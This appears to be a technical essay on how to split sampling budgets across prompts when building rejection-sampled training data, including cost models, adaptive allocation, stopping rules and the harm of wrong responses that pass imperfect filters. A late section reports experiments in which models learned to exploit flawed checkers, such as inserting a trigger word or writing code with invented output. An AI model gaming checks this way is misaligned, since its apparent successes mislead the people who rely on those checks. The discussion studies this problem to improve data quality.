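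A threshold is harder to set than m. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) point out in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* that reward models learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so their raw scores aren't comparable across prompts. A single minimum score could accept nearly all responses to one prompt and none to another. A percentile for each prompt avoids this, but the developer has to estimate it from that prompt's accepted responses, and a hard prompt may have only one or two.

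A threshold can also remove a prompt altogether. Keeping only the top quarter of passing responses lowers the hardest prompt's pass rate from 0.01 to 0.0025, which raises its chance of having no response after 64 draws from 53% to 85%. Selecting the best passing response for each prompt avoids this added loss, because every prompt with at least one passing response keeps one.

### What a kept response costs

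Draws are a convenient unit, but they leave out several costs. Let g be the cost of generating one response, v the cost of checking it, t the cost of training on it, and s the share of accepted responses that the developer keeps. Each kept response then costs

$$\frac{g+v}{ps}+t.$$

Hard prompts tend to have longer responses, which makes each draw more expensive as well as less likely to pass. Suppose responses to the three example prompts average 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, that generating 1,000 tokens costs one unit, and that each check costs 0.2. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as generation, because it needs a backward pass too. With one pass over the data, the costs per kept response are:

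| Pass rate | Keep all | Keep one in four | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 28 | 94 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 432 | 1,692 | 3.9 |

An accepted response to the hardest prompt takes 50 times as many draws as one to the easiest, and it costs 80 times as much under the cost measure used here. Strict selection is also relatively cheap on the easiest prompt, where training accounts for more than half the cost of keeping everything.

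These figures measure the amount of arithmetic, but generation and training use hardware very differently. Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, timed reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-parameter model. Generation time per token fell 21-fold as they increased the number of responses per GPU from 8 to 512, but the training update ran out of memory beyond 32 responses per GPU.

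Their method, PODS, therefore draws many responses but trains on only a few, chosen to make the rewards vary as much as possible. With right-or-wrong rewards, it chooses half passes and half failures where possible. In tests on eight processors, GRPO and PODS both drew 512 responses per prompt, and PODS trained on 128 of them. On a single processor, PODS drew 32 or 64 and trained on a quarter, while GRPO drew 8 or 16 and trained on all of them. PODS reached GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times as fast in every setting. Xu and colleagues varied the number of draws in one setting, where about 64 worked best and results got worse beyond 128.

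Keeping only the highest-reward responses worked worse. The top responses often have nearly equal rewards, so they give GRPO little training signal. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning doesn't have this problem because it trains on accepted responses directly.

PODS reduces the compute used for updates but not for draws. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, notes that selecting responses afterwards can't recover the compute used to generate them. According to the survey, the gains should be largest where extra draws take little compute compared with updates. That seems to be the case for agents that call tools over several turns, since *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that updates took most of the running time even with four draws per prompt.

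The best number of draws also depends on the total budget. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that in reinforcement learning, this number rises with sampling compute and then levels off at a point that varies with the model, the dataset and the difficulty of the problems.

Sampling in several rounds also adds waiting time, since each round lasts as long as its longest response.

### The value of the next draw

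A draw that fails the filter adds nothing to a prompt's best accepted response. If that response has score b, and S is the score of a new accepted response, the next draw raises the best score on average by

$$p\cdot E[\max(S-b,\,0)].$$

The expected gain from the next draw is therefore the pass rate $p$ times the expected gain from one more accepted response. A developer who knows only that $m$ responses have passed can estimate this as $p(E_{m+1}-E_m)$, where $E_m$ is the expected best score among $m$ accepted responses. If scores are normally distributed, the second accepted response raises the expected best score by 0.56 standard deviations, the third by 0.28 and the tenth by 0.05.

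If each of the three example prompts has one accepted response, the gain from the next draw is 0.28 for the easiest, 0.056 for the middle one and 0.0056 for the hardest. The rule therefore favours the easiest prompt until its gain falls below the middle prompt's.

Getting one accepted response for every prompt takes 112 draws on average, which leaves 80 of the usual 192. The marginal rule splits these 80 evenly between the two easier prompts, so the prompts end up with about 21, 5 and 1 accepted responses, from easiest to hardest. The coverage rule instead sends most of its draws to the hardest prompt.

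A pipeline can use the two aims in order:

1. Sample every prompt in stages, dropping each one once it has an accepted response or reaches its cap.
2. Spend what is left on the prompts where another draw is expected to raise the best score most.

The adaptive sampling of Zhang and colleagues follows the first step.

Another option is to assign a value V to a prompt's first accepted response and use a single rule throughout. For a prompt with no acceptances, the next draw is worth pV. If V is 5 standard deviations, the hardest prompt's first draw is worth 0.05, so the rule doesn't sample that prompt until the easiest prompt has about six accepted responses and the middle one has two. V would have to exceed 28 for the hardest prompt's first acceptance to take priority over the easiest prompt's second. To choose V, the developer has to state how much quality on easy prompts they would give up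 to get an accepted response on a hard one. The two-step procedure leaves that tradeoff implicit.

### AdaBoN

The marginal rule requires each prompt's score distribution, which the developer doesn't know in advance. Raman, Asi and Kale (2026), in *AdaBoN*, estimate it with a pilot and then divide the remaining draws among a batch of prompts. Their method has two stages of sampling:

1. Make d draws for every prompt and score them. Estimate each prompt's score distribution by placing a small normal curve around every observed score.
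2. Simulate further draws from these estimates to find how much each one would raise the prompt's best score. Assign the remaining draws one at a time to the prompt with the largest expected gain, then make them all at once.

For any score distribution with a finite mean, each further draw raises the expected best score by no more than the previous draw did, because earlier draws can only have raised the score that a new draw has to beat. Assigning draws one at a time to the prompt with the largest expected gain is therefore optimal if the estimated gains are correct.

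A simplified example shows how a pilot can help. Two prompts have success rates of 0.95 and 0.05, the budget is 50 draws, and a prompt scores 1 if at least one of its draws succeeds. Giving each prompt 25 draws yields an expected total of 1.72. If the developer instead makes 10 pilot draws for each prompt, then gives the other 30 to whichever has no success yet, the expected total rises to 1.87. Someone who knew both rates could reach 1.91 by giving the easy prompt two draws and the hard one 48, so the two-stage method achieves most of the possible gain. With 100 draws, equal sampling already reaches 1.92, and the two-stage method with the same pilot reaches 1.99.

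This gain comes entirely from coverage, because further successes on a prompt add nothing after the first. The experiments used graded reward scores and found smaller gains. Raman and colleagues tested 12 combinations of language and reward models on batches of five prompts, with an average of 120 draws per prompt. The pilot used 90 draws per prompt, so the method controlled only 150 of each batch's 600 draws.

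AdaBoN's win rate is how often its best scores added up to more than those from equal sampling, counting a tie as half a win. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the median batch had a win rate of 54% to 62%, depending on the models. The weakest result was 49%, for one combination of models on a set of safety prompts. Its scores bunched near the top of their range, where more draws help little. Larger batches did better, probably because they offer more chances to move draws to a prompt that needs them. Dividing the remaining draws in proportion to the standard deviation of the scores was no better than equal sampling.

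Raman and colleagues also report that AdaBoN could compete with equal sampling that had a 20% larger budget. They base this on how large equal sampling's budget can grow before it overtakes AdaBoN, a measure with medians of 148 to 153 draws per prompt on AlpacaEval. But equal sampling with 120 draws would itself get about 148 on this measure if both methods share the same draws, as the paper's formula implies, because extra draws often leave all five best scores unchanged. The true saving may therefore be much smaller.

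### Stopping when draws and time have a price

AdaBoN can't save any draws on a single prompt because there is no other prompt to give them to. Jacobson and colleagues note that it would always use the full budget, in two batches instead of one, so the user would wait about twice as long for the same number of responses.

The alternative is to assign a penalty to each draw and stop when the expected gain from another draw falls below it. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats this as the Pandora's box problem, in which a person pays to open boxes with random prizes and decides when to stop. If the score distribution is known, the best rule is to stop once a score reaches a fixed threshold, but no single policy can guarantee a small loss for every distribution when it is unknown.

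Jacobson and colleagues replace each score by its percentile u among the model's responses to that prompt, which makes one price meaningful across prompts. The expected gain in percentile from N more responses is then

$$\frac{N}{N+1}-u+\frac{u^{N+1}}{N+1}.$$

For one more response this is $(1-u)^2/2$. With a filter, and u measured among accepted responses, the next draw is worth $p(1-u)^2/2$. At a price of c per draw, the developer should stop once the best accepted response is above percentile

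$$1-\sqrt{2c/p}.$$

If c is 0.001 and having no accepted response counts as zero, sampling for the three example prompts stops at the 94th, 86th and 55th percentiles, after an average of 32, 71 and 224 draws. The hardest prompt still uses the most draws, but its stopping threshold is much lower.

Sampling one response at a time makes this rule efficient but slow. Jacobson and colleagues allow two batches, and decide whether to draw the second by weighing its expected gain against the extra draws and the wait. They predict the wait from how long the first batch took, because whatever slowed that batch, such as a busy server, will probably slow the next one too.

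They tested the policy in simulations with 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set. When waiting carried no penalty, it matched the reward of best-of-40 with 10% fewer draws. A version given the exact score distributions used 25% fewer draws, and sampling one at a time with the same information would have used 49% fewer. Imperfect estimates therefore lost more than half of the savings possible with two batches.

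When each second of waiting counted as 100 draws, the policy reduced the combined total of draws and waiting time by 28% if the wait grew in proportion to batch size, by 3% if only half of the wait did, and not at all if batch size didn't affect the wait. A single large batch is hard to improve on if a server can generate 40 responses as quickly as 10.

### When a threshold is the optimal policy

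The previous section mentioned that Sriraman and Block limit how far selection can raise the probability of any response. Their exact result is a case where a threshold is the best possible policy. Let $\pi_0$ be the original distribution and $\pi$ the selected one. They maximise the average reward score minus the penalty

$$R_{\max}\sum_y\max\left(\pi(y)-M\pi_0(y),\,0\right),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible score and the lowest is zero. The sum is the probability that selection adds beyond M times the original. The optimal policy samples from the top 1/M of scores and leaves the relative probabilities within that group unchanged.

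Moving probability to a better response can raise the average score by at most $R_{\max}$ per unit of probability, and the penalty for exceeding the limit is exactly that much. Exceeding the limit therefore never gives a net gain, and the best policy within it gives the best responses M times their original probability until the total reaches one.

The result holds only if scores are bounded and the penalty weight is at least $R_{\max}$. With a smaller weight, the gain from exceeding the limit can outweigh the penalty, and the best policy may be more complicated. If several responses tie at the cutoff, the policy must break the tie at random. In practice, a developer can draw N responses and return a random one from the top N/M. For example, with 64 accepted responses and M = 4, the developer would return a random one from the top 16.

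Their guarantee limits how far the policy's win rate against an ordinary response can fall below that of any chosen target policy. Up to a constant factor, the gap is at most the sum of three terms: the part of the target that exceeds the limit M, an error of Mε, and 1/N. Here ε measures how often the reward model puts two ordinary responses in the wrong order. Because the error term depends on M and not on N, the developer can draw more samples without selecting more strictly. Sriraman and Block still expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice when developers can tune n, since M needs tuning too.

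The theorem doesn't make thresholds best under every penalty. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy weights each response by an exponential function of its score, which is why best of 10 beat the top-quarter threshold at the same divergence. In *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) prove that a broad class of acceptance rules, including best-of-m and thresholds, is optimal under a KL penalty if the reward is replaced by the logarithm of a response's chance of acceptance. A developer therefore has to decide which reward and penalty reflect the actual goal before using optimality to choose a rule.

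### Keeping more responses or adding questions

The calculations so far value a prompt by its best response, which suits a system that returns one answer. Training can also benefit from several different solutions to the same problem. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) drew 30 solutions per mathematics problem and trained models on either all the correct ones or just one per problem. Keeping all the correct solutions worked better for all three models. Keeping one correct solution from 30 draws still beat drawing only one, so both coverage and variety helped.

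Adding more responses brings smaller and smaller gains, however. In *When Does Generating More Help?*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) sampled a teacher model on about 1,800 mathematics and 2,000 physics questions until each had 32 correct responses, then trained smaller models on 1 to 32 of those responses per question. Going from 16 to 32 raised accuracy by 1.6 to 2.6 points with the stronger teacher. With the weaker teacher, accuracy rose by less than a point in two of four cases and didn't rise in the other two.

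At large budgets, adding new questions worked better than adding more responses per question for the same number of training examples. In physics, using every question with fewer responses each was best at all the budgets tested. In mathematics, it was about equal to using a quarter of the questions at the smallest budget and better at the largest. The smaller question sets were random subsets, so an accepted response should have taken about as many draws in each set, and the comparison also roughly holds for equal numbers of draws.

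Guo and colleagues also chose the most varied correct responses from the 32 sampled for each question, but this was no better than taking the first ones that passed. They didn't select by reward score, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from best-of-m. But it suggests that a developer should compare any selection rule with plain rejection sampling on the same number of examples before drawing the extra samples.

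### Drawing from a cheaper model

A developer can also get more draws for the same money by using a smaller model. The cost of generating a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so Bansal and colleagues compared three draws from Gemma2-9B with one from Gemma2-27B, and 30 draws from the smaller model with 10 from the larger.

On MATH, the smaller model's coverage was 11% higher at the small budget and 6% higher at the large one. It also produced 86% and 125% more distinct correct solutions per problem, respectively. In a human check, however, the share of its accepted solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning was 7% higher.

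Models trained on the smaller model's solutions were more accurate on MATH than models trained on Gemma2-27B's solutions. The relative gains were about 6% at both budgets for a separate 7-billion-parameter model and 4% to 6% for Gemma2-27B itself. With the same number of draws from each model, the smaller model's data was worse, so the advantage came from the extra draws.

The gains were larger when prices differed more. In August 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro cost 35 times as much per output token as Gemini 1.5 Flash. Replacing one Pro draw per problem with 35 Flash draws, at the same total price, raised coverage from 61% to 81%, and models trained on the Flash draws did 11% to 32% better in relative terms. Five Flash draws, at about 15% of the cost, still covered 69% of problems and gave relative gains of 6% to 19%. Those prices are old, but any two models can be compared by the cost of an accepted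 response, which is the price of a draw divided by the pass rate.

The model with the better ratio can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose a cheaper model costs a third as much per draw and has pass rates of 0.4, 0.05 and 0.001 on the three example prompts. If a draw from the stronger model costs one unit, an accepted response costs 0.8, 6.7 and 333 units from the cheaper model, against 2, 10 and 100 from the stronger one. The developer should use the cheaper model for the two easier prompts and the stronger one for the hardest. An average pass rate would hide this difference, and mixing the models in fixed proportions doesn't exploit it. When Bansal and colleagues combined 5 draws from the large Gemma model with 15 from the small one on every problem, coverage was slightly lower than with 30 small-model draws, and two of the three trained models did worse.

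*Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) gives a rule for choosing between models when the goal is to return a good answer. The rule assigns one penalty to each draw from the weak model and another to each query to the strong one. For each prompt, the system chooses the number of weak draws that maximizes expected value minus their total penalty. It then queries the strong model only if the expected improvement over the best weak response exceeds the penalty for the query.

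The case for drawing more samples from a weaker model depends on the filter. When Bansal and colleagues had no known answers to check solutions against, data from the larger Gemma model was slightly better than data from the smaller one, whether they kept every solution or filtered them with a language model judge. Flash data still beat Pro data in this setting. But with no filtering, five Flash samples per problem trained two of the three models better than 35 did, probably because the larger set contained more wrong solutions.

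## Wrong responses that pass the filter on hard prompts

Even an accurate filter passes some wrong responses, and on a hard prompt these can outnumber the correct ones. An allocation that favours hard prompts therefore changes the proportion of wrong responses in the dataset.

### How many accepted responses are good

Let t be the chance that a good response passes. A draw is good and passes with probability $tq$, and it is bad and passes with probability $f(1-q)$, where q is the true success rate and f the false acceptance rate. The pass rate p is the sum of the two. By Bayes' rule, the share of accepted responses that are good is

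$$\frac{tq}{tq+f(1-q)}.$$

Earlier sections treated the filter as error-free, so p and q were equal. Now suppose the three example prompts have true success rates of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, and the filter passes every good response (t = 1) and 2% of bad ones (f = 0.02).

| True success rate | Pass rate | Share of accepted that are good | Good accepted in 64 draws | Wrong accepted in 64 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
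| 0.5 | 0.51 | 98% | 32 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.118 | 85% | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 34% | 0.64 | 1.3 |

This calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. Filtering multiplies the odds that a response is good by t/f, which is 50 here. The hardest prompt starts at odds of 1 to 99, so it ends at about 1 to 2. About as many wrong responses as good ones pass when q is close to f/t.

An error rate of 2% is low for some kinds of filter. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers. Rules that match mathematical answers seldom accept a wrong one, and mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. Language models that judge answers tend to err by accepting wrong ones. In one study of a mathematics benchmark, a judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. At those rates, the share of passing responses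 that are correct would be 71%, 22% and 2% for the three example prompts.

Both t and f can vary from prompt to prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 49% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. If t fell to 0.51 on the hardest example prompt, the good share there would drop from 34% to 20%.

### Equal draws and equal quotas

With 64 draws per prompt, about 42 responses pass, of which three (7%) are wrong. With a quota of four accepted responses per prompt, the dataset has 12 responses, of which an average of 3.3 (28%) are wrong. Averaging the loss within each prompt has much the same effect as a quota.

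The number of wrong responses accepted hardly depends on the allocation, though. Each draw adds a wrong acceptance with probability $f(1-q)$, which is 0.01 for the easiest prompt and 0.0198 for the hardest. So 192 draws produce between 1.9 and 3.8 wrong acceptances on average, however the developer splits them. The average number of good responses accepted ranges from 96 if every draw goes to the easiest prompt to 1.9 if every draw goes to the hardest. Quotas raise the wrong share mainly because they yield fewer good responses to easy prompts, and a developer with plenty of those may not miss them.

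### Impossible prompts that look merely hard

The pass rate can also be written as $p=f+(t-f)q$, so it can't fall below $f$ as long as good responses pass more often than bad ones. A prompt that the model can never solve still has a pass rate of 2%, while the hardest example prompt has 3%. Telling these two apart with a 5% chance of error one way and 10% the other takes about 2,100 draws, even if the developer knows $f$ exactly for that prompt.

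Adaptive rules therefore keep sampling impossible prompts. Filling a quota of four passing responses for one takes 200 draws on average, and all four responses are wrong. A rule that allocates draws in proportion to 1/p gives the impossible prompt 1.5 times as many draws as the hardest solvable prompt. Stopping after a long run of failures doesn't help much. The stopping rule with a uniform prior allowed 198 failures, and an impossible prompt has a 98% chance of passing at least once in that many draws, after which it counts as covered.

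A prompt with a wrong reference answer can be worse, because the filter rejects every correct response and accepts the ones that make the same mistake as the reference. The prompt's own f is then the chance that the model makes that mistake, which might be 0.1 or 0.3 for a common one. The pass rate doesn't look suspicious, and the quota fills with responses that all make the same error.

### Responses that took many attempts

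Across a pool of prompts, a late first acceptance is more likely to be wrong than an early one. Easy prompts pass early, so a late first acceptance has probably come from a hard prompt, where accepted responses are more often wrong. For a single prompt, a late acceptance is no more likely to be wrong than an early one.

If the three example prompts are equally common, the chance that a first acceptance is wrong depends on when it comes:

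| First acceptance on draw | 1 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is wrong | 7% | 19% | 31% | 58% | 66% |

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, prove that this chance always rises with the number of attempts if f is constant and true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. They also conclude that, with enough attempts, nearly everything a larger budget adds will be wrong, but this holds only if the pool contains prompts with success rates arbitrarily close to zero. In the three-prompt example, the chance levels off at 66%.

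In one experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters answered each mathematics problem up to eight times, and an answer-matching filter marked the responses. Three mathematicians with doctorates then checked 100 accepted responses from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group a response came from. They judged 28% of the responses wrong for problems with one pass and one failure in the first two attempts, 35% for problems that first passed on the third or fourth attempt, and 49% for problems that first passed between the fifth and eighth.

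These shares are far higher than a matching rule's errors could explain. Rao and colleagues told their language model judges to also fail correct answers that rested on a guess or a broken argument, and most of the responses that the mathematicians rejected were presumably of this kind. If such responses count as wrong, a constant f of about 0.19 with evenly spread success rates would give roughly 28%, 39% and 53%, so the simple model fits quite well. With 100 responses in each group, only the gap between the first and last groups is clearly larger than chance.

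In another test, Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0". Sampling found a response that matched the false answer 4.3% of the time with 2 draws per problem and 28.1% of the time with 16. A fixed 2.2% chance of a match per draw would give 4.3% and 30%, so the extra draws are enough to explain the increase, though Rao and colleagues describe large budgets as adversarial mining of the filter's flaws.

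### A ceiling that more draws can't raise

The same arithmetic limits a system that returns one accepted response to a user. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance that the response is good when the system makes N draws and picks at random among those that pass:

$$\frac{tq}{p}\left[1-(1-p)^N\right].$$

The bracket is the chance that anything passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction in front is the good share from Bayes' rule and doesn't change with N. For the hardest example prompt, 64 draws give a good response 29% of the time, a wrong one 57% of the time and nothing 14% of the time. More draws can never raise the chance of a good response above 34% with this filter. With a perfect filter, that chance would be 47% at 64 draws and would keep rising with more.

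Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had already made the argument for code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They filtered programs with the original tests of two programming benchmarks, then used much larger test sets to judge whether the programs were correct. They drew at least 200 samples per task on one benchmark and 50 on the other. For several weaker models, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single unfiltered draw from GPT-4o, and no number of additional draws could close that gap.

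Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many draws are worth making when a wrong program does damage. If a good response is worth 1 and a wrong one does c worth of harm, returning an accepted response is worthwhile only when its chance of being good exceeds $c/(1+c)$, which is 80% at c = 4. In the pool of three example prompts, the developer should then stop after four draws, because a first acceptance on the fifth is wrong 23% of the time. In their data, the best number of draws at c = 4 was likewise five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with free computation. At lower values of c, the best number varied a lot between models.

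Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' accepted programs are wrong more often. Iyengar, partly with the same data, found that stronger models' wrong programs are more likely to pass, with f ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both can be true because the share of accepted responses that are good depends on q as well as f. With q = 0.9 and f = 0.31, 97% of accepted responses are good, compared with 88% when q = 0.1 and f = 0.015. A developer who trains in several rounds should still measure f again after each round, since the improved model's mistakes may be harder to catch.

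A system that picks at random among accepted responses gains nothing from sampling a prompt again after its first acceptance. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping work on each problem at its first acceptance and giving the unused samples to unsolved problems raised success by 0.56 percentage points over a fixed plan. The tests in that experiment rarely accepted wrong programs. With a less accurate filter, more of the unused samples would go to problems where most accepted responses are wrong.

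### Adding a second check

An independent second check multiplies the odds again. Suppose it passes 95% of good responses and 10% of the wrong ones that got through the first check. The combined filter has t = 0.95 and f = 0.002. With a quota of four per prompt and no cap, the effect is:

| True success rate | Draws, one check | Good share, one check | Draws, two checks | Good share, two checks |
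|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 98% | 8 | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 34 | 85% | 41 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 134 | 34% | 348 | 83% |

The share of wrong responses in the whole dataset falls from 28% to 6%. The hardest prompt now needs many more draws, mostly to replace wrong responses. The number of draws per good response rises from 100 to 105.

With a cap of 128 draws, the second check also lowers the hardest prompt's coverage, its chance of having any accepted response, from 98% to 77%. Its chance of having a good accepted response only falls from 72% to 71%. A developer who tracks only coverage would therefore overestimate the harm done by the second check.

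If the second check is slow or expensive, the developer can run it only on prompts with low pass rates. Skipping the easiest of the three prompts raises the share of wrong responses from 6% to 7%. This saves little with equal quotas but a lot with equal draws, where 33 of the 42 responses that pass the first check belong to the easiest prompt.

The second check raises the hardest prompt's good share to 83% only if its errors are independent of the first check's. If a third of the wrong responses that pass the first check would also pass any further check, the second check raises the share to only 55%, and no number of such checks could raise it above about 60%. Iyengar's data suggest that this is realistic, since a third of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 benchmark problems passed at least six of eight language model judges.

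Asking more judges can then lower the good share. Iyengar compared one randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine such calls. On MATH-500, the vote accepted 2.6% more correct answers and 5.2% more wrong ones, in relative terms, and the good share fell on 61% of problems. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and the final success rate with 64 draws rose by 4.8 points. Repeated checking helps only if it raises the ratio t/f, which a developer can test on a few hundred labelled responses.

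Adding a different kind of check seems more promising than adding another judge of the same kind. For code, this could be a set of tests written by someone else. For mathematics, a model could examine the reasoning after a rule has matched the answer.

### Floors, audits and repairs

A floor on the pass rate is a remedy that takes fewer resources. Dropping prompts whose pass rate is below $f/(1-g)$ is enough to ensure that at least a share g of each remaining prompt's accepted responses are good. For g = 0.8 and f = 0.02, the floor is 0.1.

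A pass-rate floor of 0.1 removes the hardest example prompt along with the impossible ones, so it gives up the prompts that adaptive allocation was meant to reach. It can also wrongly remove prompts just above the boundary. The middle prompt's pass rate is 0.118, but its measured rate over 64 draws falls below 0.1 about 36% of the time. The floor also can't catch a wrong reference answer that matches a common mistake.

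Someone has to check accepted responses to set any of these numbers. Grouping prompts by pass rate and checking the same number of responses in each group works better than sampling randomly from the whole dataset. With equal draws, a random sample of 100 responses would include about five from the hardest prompt, too few to reveal that most of its accepted responses are wrong. Rao and colleagues checked equal numbers of responses per group, but grouped them by number of attempts. If 34 of 100 responses in a group are good, the true share is probably between 25% and 43%.

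Checking by group also lets the developer calculate the share of wrong responses under any allocation, by weighting each group's result by its share of the data. A single audit would have given both the 7% for equal draws and the 28% for equal quotas. The reviewers shouldn't know which group a response comes from. They should also check some rejected responses, because a prompt may have a low pass rate only because the filter rejects correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct.

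The language models that Rao and colleagues tried are not a safe substitute for people here. In the group that needed the most attempts, the mathematicians rejected 49%, while two judge models rejected 24% and 13%. Those were open models from 2024 and early 2025. Current ones may do better, but someone would still have to compare them with human checks on hard prompts.

For code, a developer can automate most of the audit by running a second, larger set of tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, drew 16 programs per task before training and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted which tasks would reward such programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the tasks flagged this way, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

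The method works least well on hard tasks. If only four of the 16 programs pass and all four are correct, that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of up to 60% among accepted programs. The extra tests also have faults. Zhang reviewed 2,821 programs that had failed them and found that only about half were truly wrong.

Once an audit has found a bad prompt, the developer can repair it or drop it. Repair is worthwhile when a few prompts account for most of the wrong responses that pass. Gupta and Joshi report that fixing the 18 worst test sets in Zhang's experiment removes about half of the falsely rewarded programs. The only remedy they found effective against wrong reference answers was to check the answers again.

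Rao and colleagues propose repairing the responses instead. Their method, PACE, samples two responses per problem. If both fail, it shows the model one failed attempt and the reference answer, and asks for a corrected solution. It then removes the final answer and keeps the solution only if the model can recover that answer from the reasoning. They use the results in preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another.

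PACE matched or slightly beat training on 16 draws per problem for two of three models and was 0.3 points behind for the third, while using about a fifth of the processing time. But it is a doubtful choice for rejection-sampling fine-tuning. When Rao and colleagues fine-tuned on the corrected solutions alone, accuracy was 11.0%, compared with 22.2% for the full method and 17.9% for the untrained model. PACE also relies on the reference answer, so it can't help with a prompt whose reference is wrong.

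### How much harm do wrong responses do?

Training on mostly wrong responses can improve a model. If the model learned the distribution of accepted responses exactly, one round of training would raise its success rate on the hardest example prompt from 1% to 34%, even though two thirds of the accepted responses to that prompt are wrong. The effect of later rounds depends on the kind of error.

Suppose the filter errs at random, passing any wrong response 2% of the time. At the start of the second round, the model gives good responses 34% of the time, so 96% of accepted responses are good, and after a third round practically all of them are. Now suppose the filter always accepts one particular kind of wrong response, which the model originally gave 2% of the time. After the first round, the model gives only good responses and that kind of wrong one. The filter passes them all, so further rounds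 leave the model at 34% good responses.

Experiments in reinforcement learning show the same split. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added random errors to the rewards of an 8-billion-parameter model learning to program. Accuracy stayed within one point of clean training with up to 20% noise and within about two points at 30%. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) explains this using t − f. Random errors mostly slow training down when t − f is positive, but training makes the model worse when it is negative. At the same t − f, false acceptances tended to do more damage than false rejections.

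*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tests filter errors that a model can learn to trigger. Models were trained on arithmetic with a filter that accepted any response containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to mostly sound working, and its accuracy levelled off too low. When the word was "python", the model began writing code with invented output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct filter. The false acceptance rate at the start of training didn't predict which of these would happen, and a run that started with a very low rate could still collapse.

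Natural errors may do less harm. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in five pairs of runs, using the original tests as the reward in one run of each pair and the extra tests in the other. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new tasks was only 0.2 points lower than with the extra tests, and the true loss is unlikely to exceed about 0.75 points. The wrong programs that passed were mostly ones the model already wrote before training, and they didn't become more common during training.

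This is good evidence that ordinary test errors can be harmless, but the experiment gave every task the same number of draws. Between 9% and 18% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, depending on which of Zhang's counts is used, and only about half of such failures came from programs that were actually wrong. Wrong programs were therefore probably under a tenth of those rewarded. A dataset built with equal quotas could easily contain three times as many.

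Tong and colleagues' results are more relevant to quotas. They drew tens of thousands of responses to some questions, so a false acceptance rate of 0.2% is enough to fill even their quota of 192 with wrong responses when the model can't solve the question. Their datasets still beat equal sampling, so either their filter made very few errors or the good responses to hard questions outweighed the bad ones.

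A response can also pass the filter by reaching the correct answer through flawed reasoning. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, had a language model check the reasoning in responses with correct answers and found flaws in 20% to 40% of them, most often on problems that the model that wrote them rarely solved. In their trials, treating these flawed responses as failures slowed improvement at first but led to higher accuracy later. They concluded that flawed solutions help a model while it has nothing better to learn from but hold it back once it can produce sound ones. This is an argument for keeping such responses to hard prompts in early rounds and filtering them out later.

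Responses with wrong answers are harder to justify keeping. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that replaced reference answers with the model's own mistakes, which is close to what a bad filter does on a hard prompt. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Most of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where fresh samples and failed responses counteract the errors. A round of fine-tuning has neither, so it probably tolerates fewer errors.

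An audit should therefore record how many responses are wrong and in what ways. In the group of errors that Zhang's tests rewarded most often, all 55 wrong programs were different. It would be much more worrying if all 55 had the same wrong answer or used the same trick, because a model can learn either from a handful of examples.
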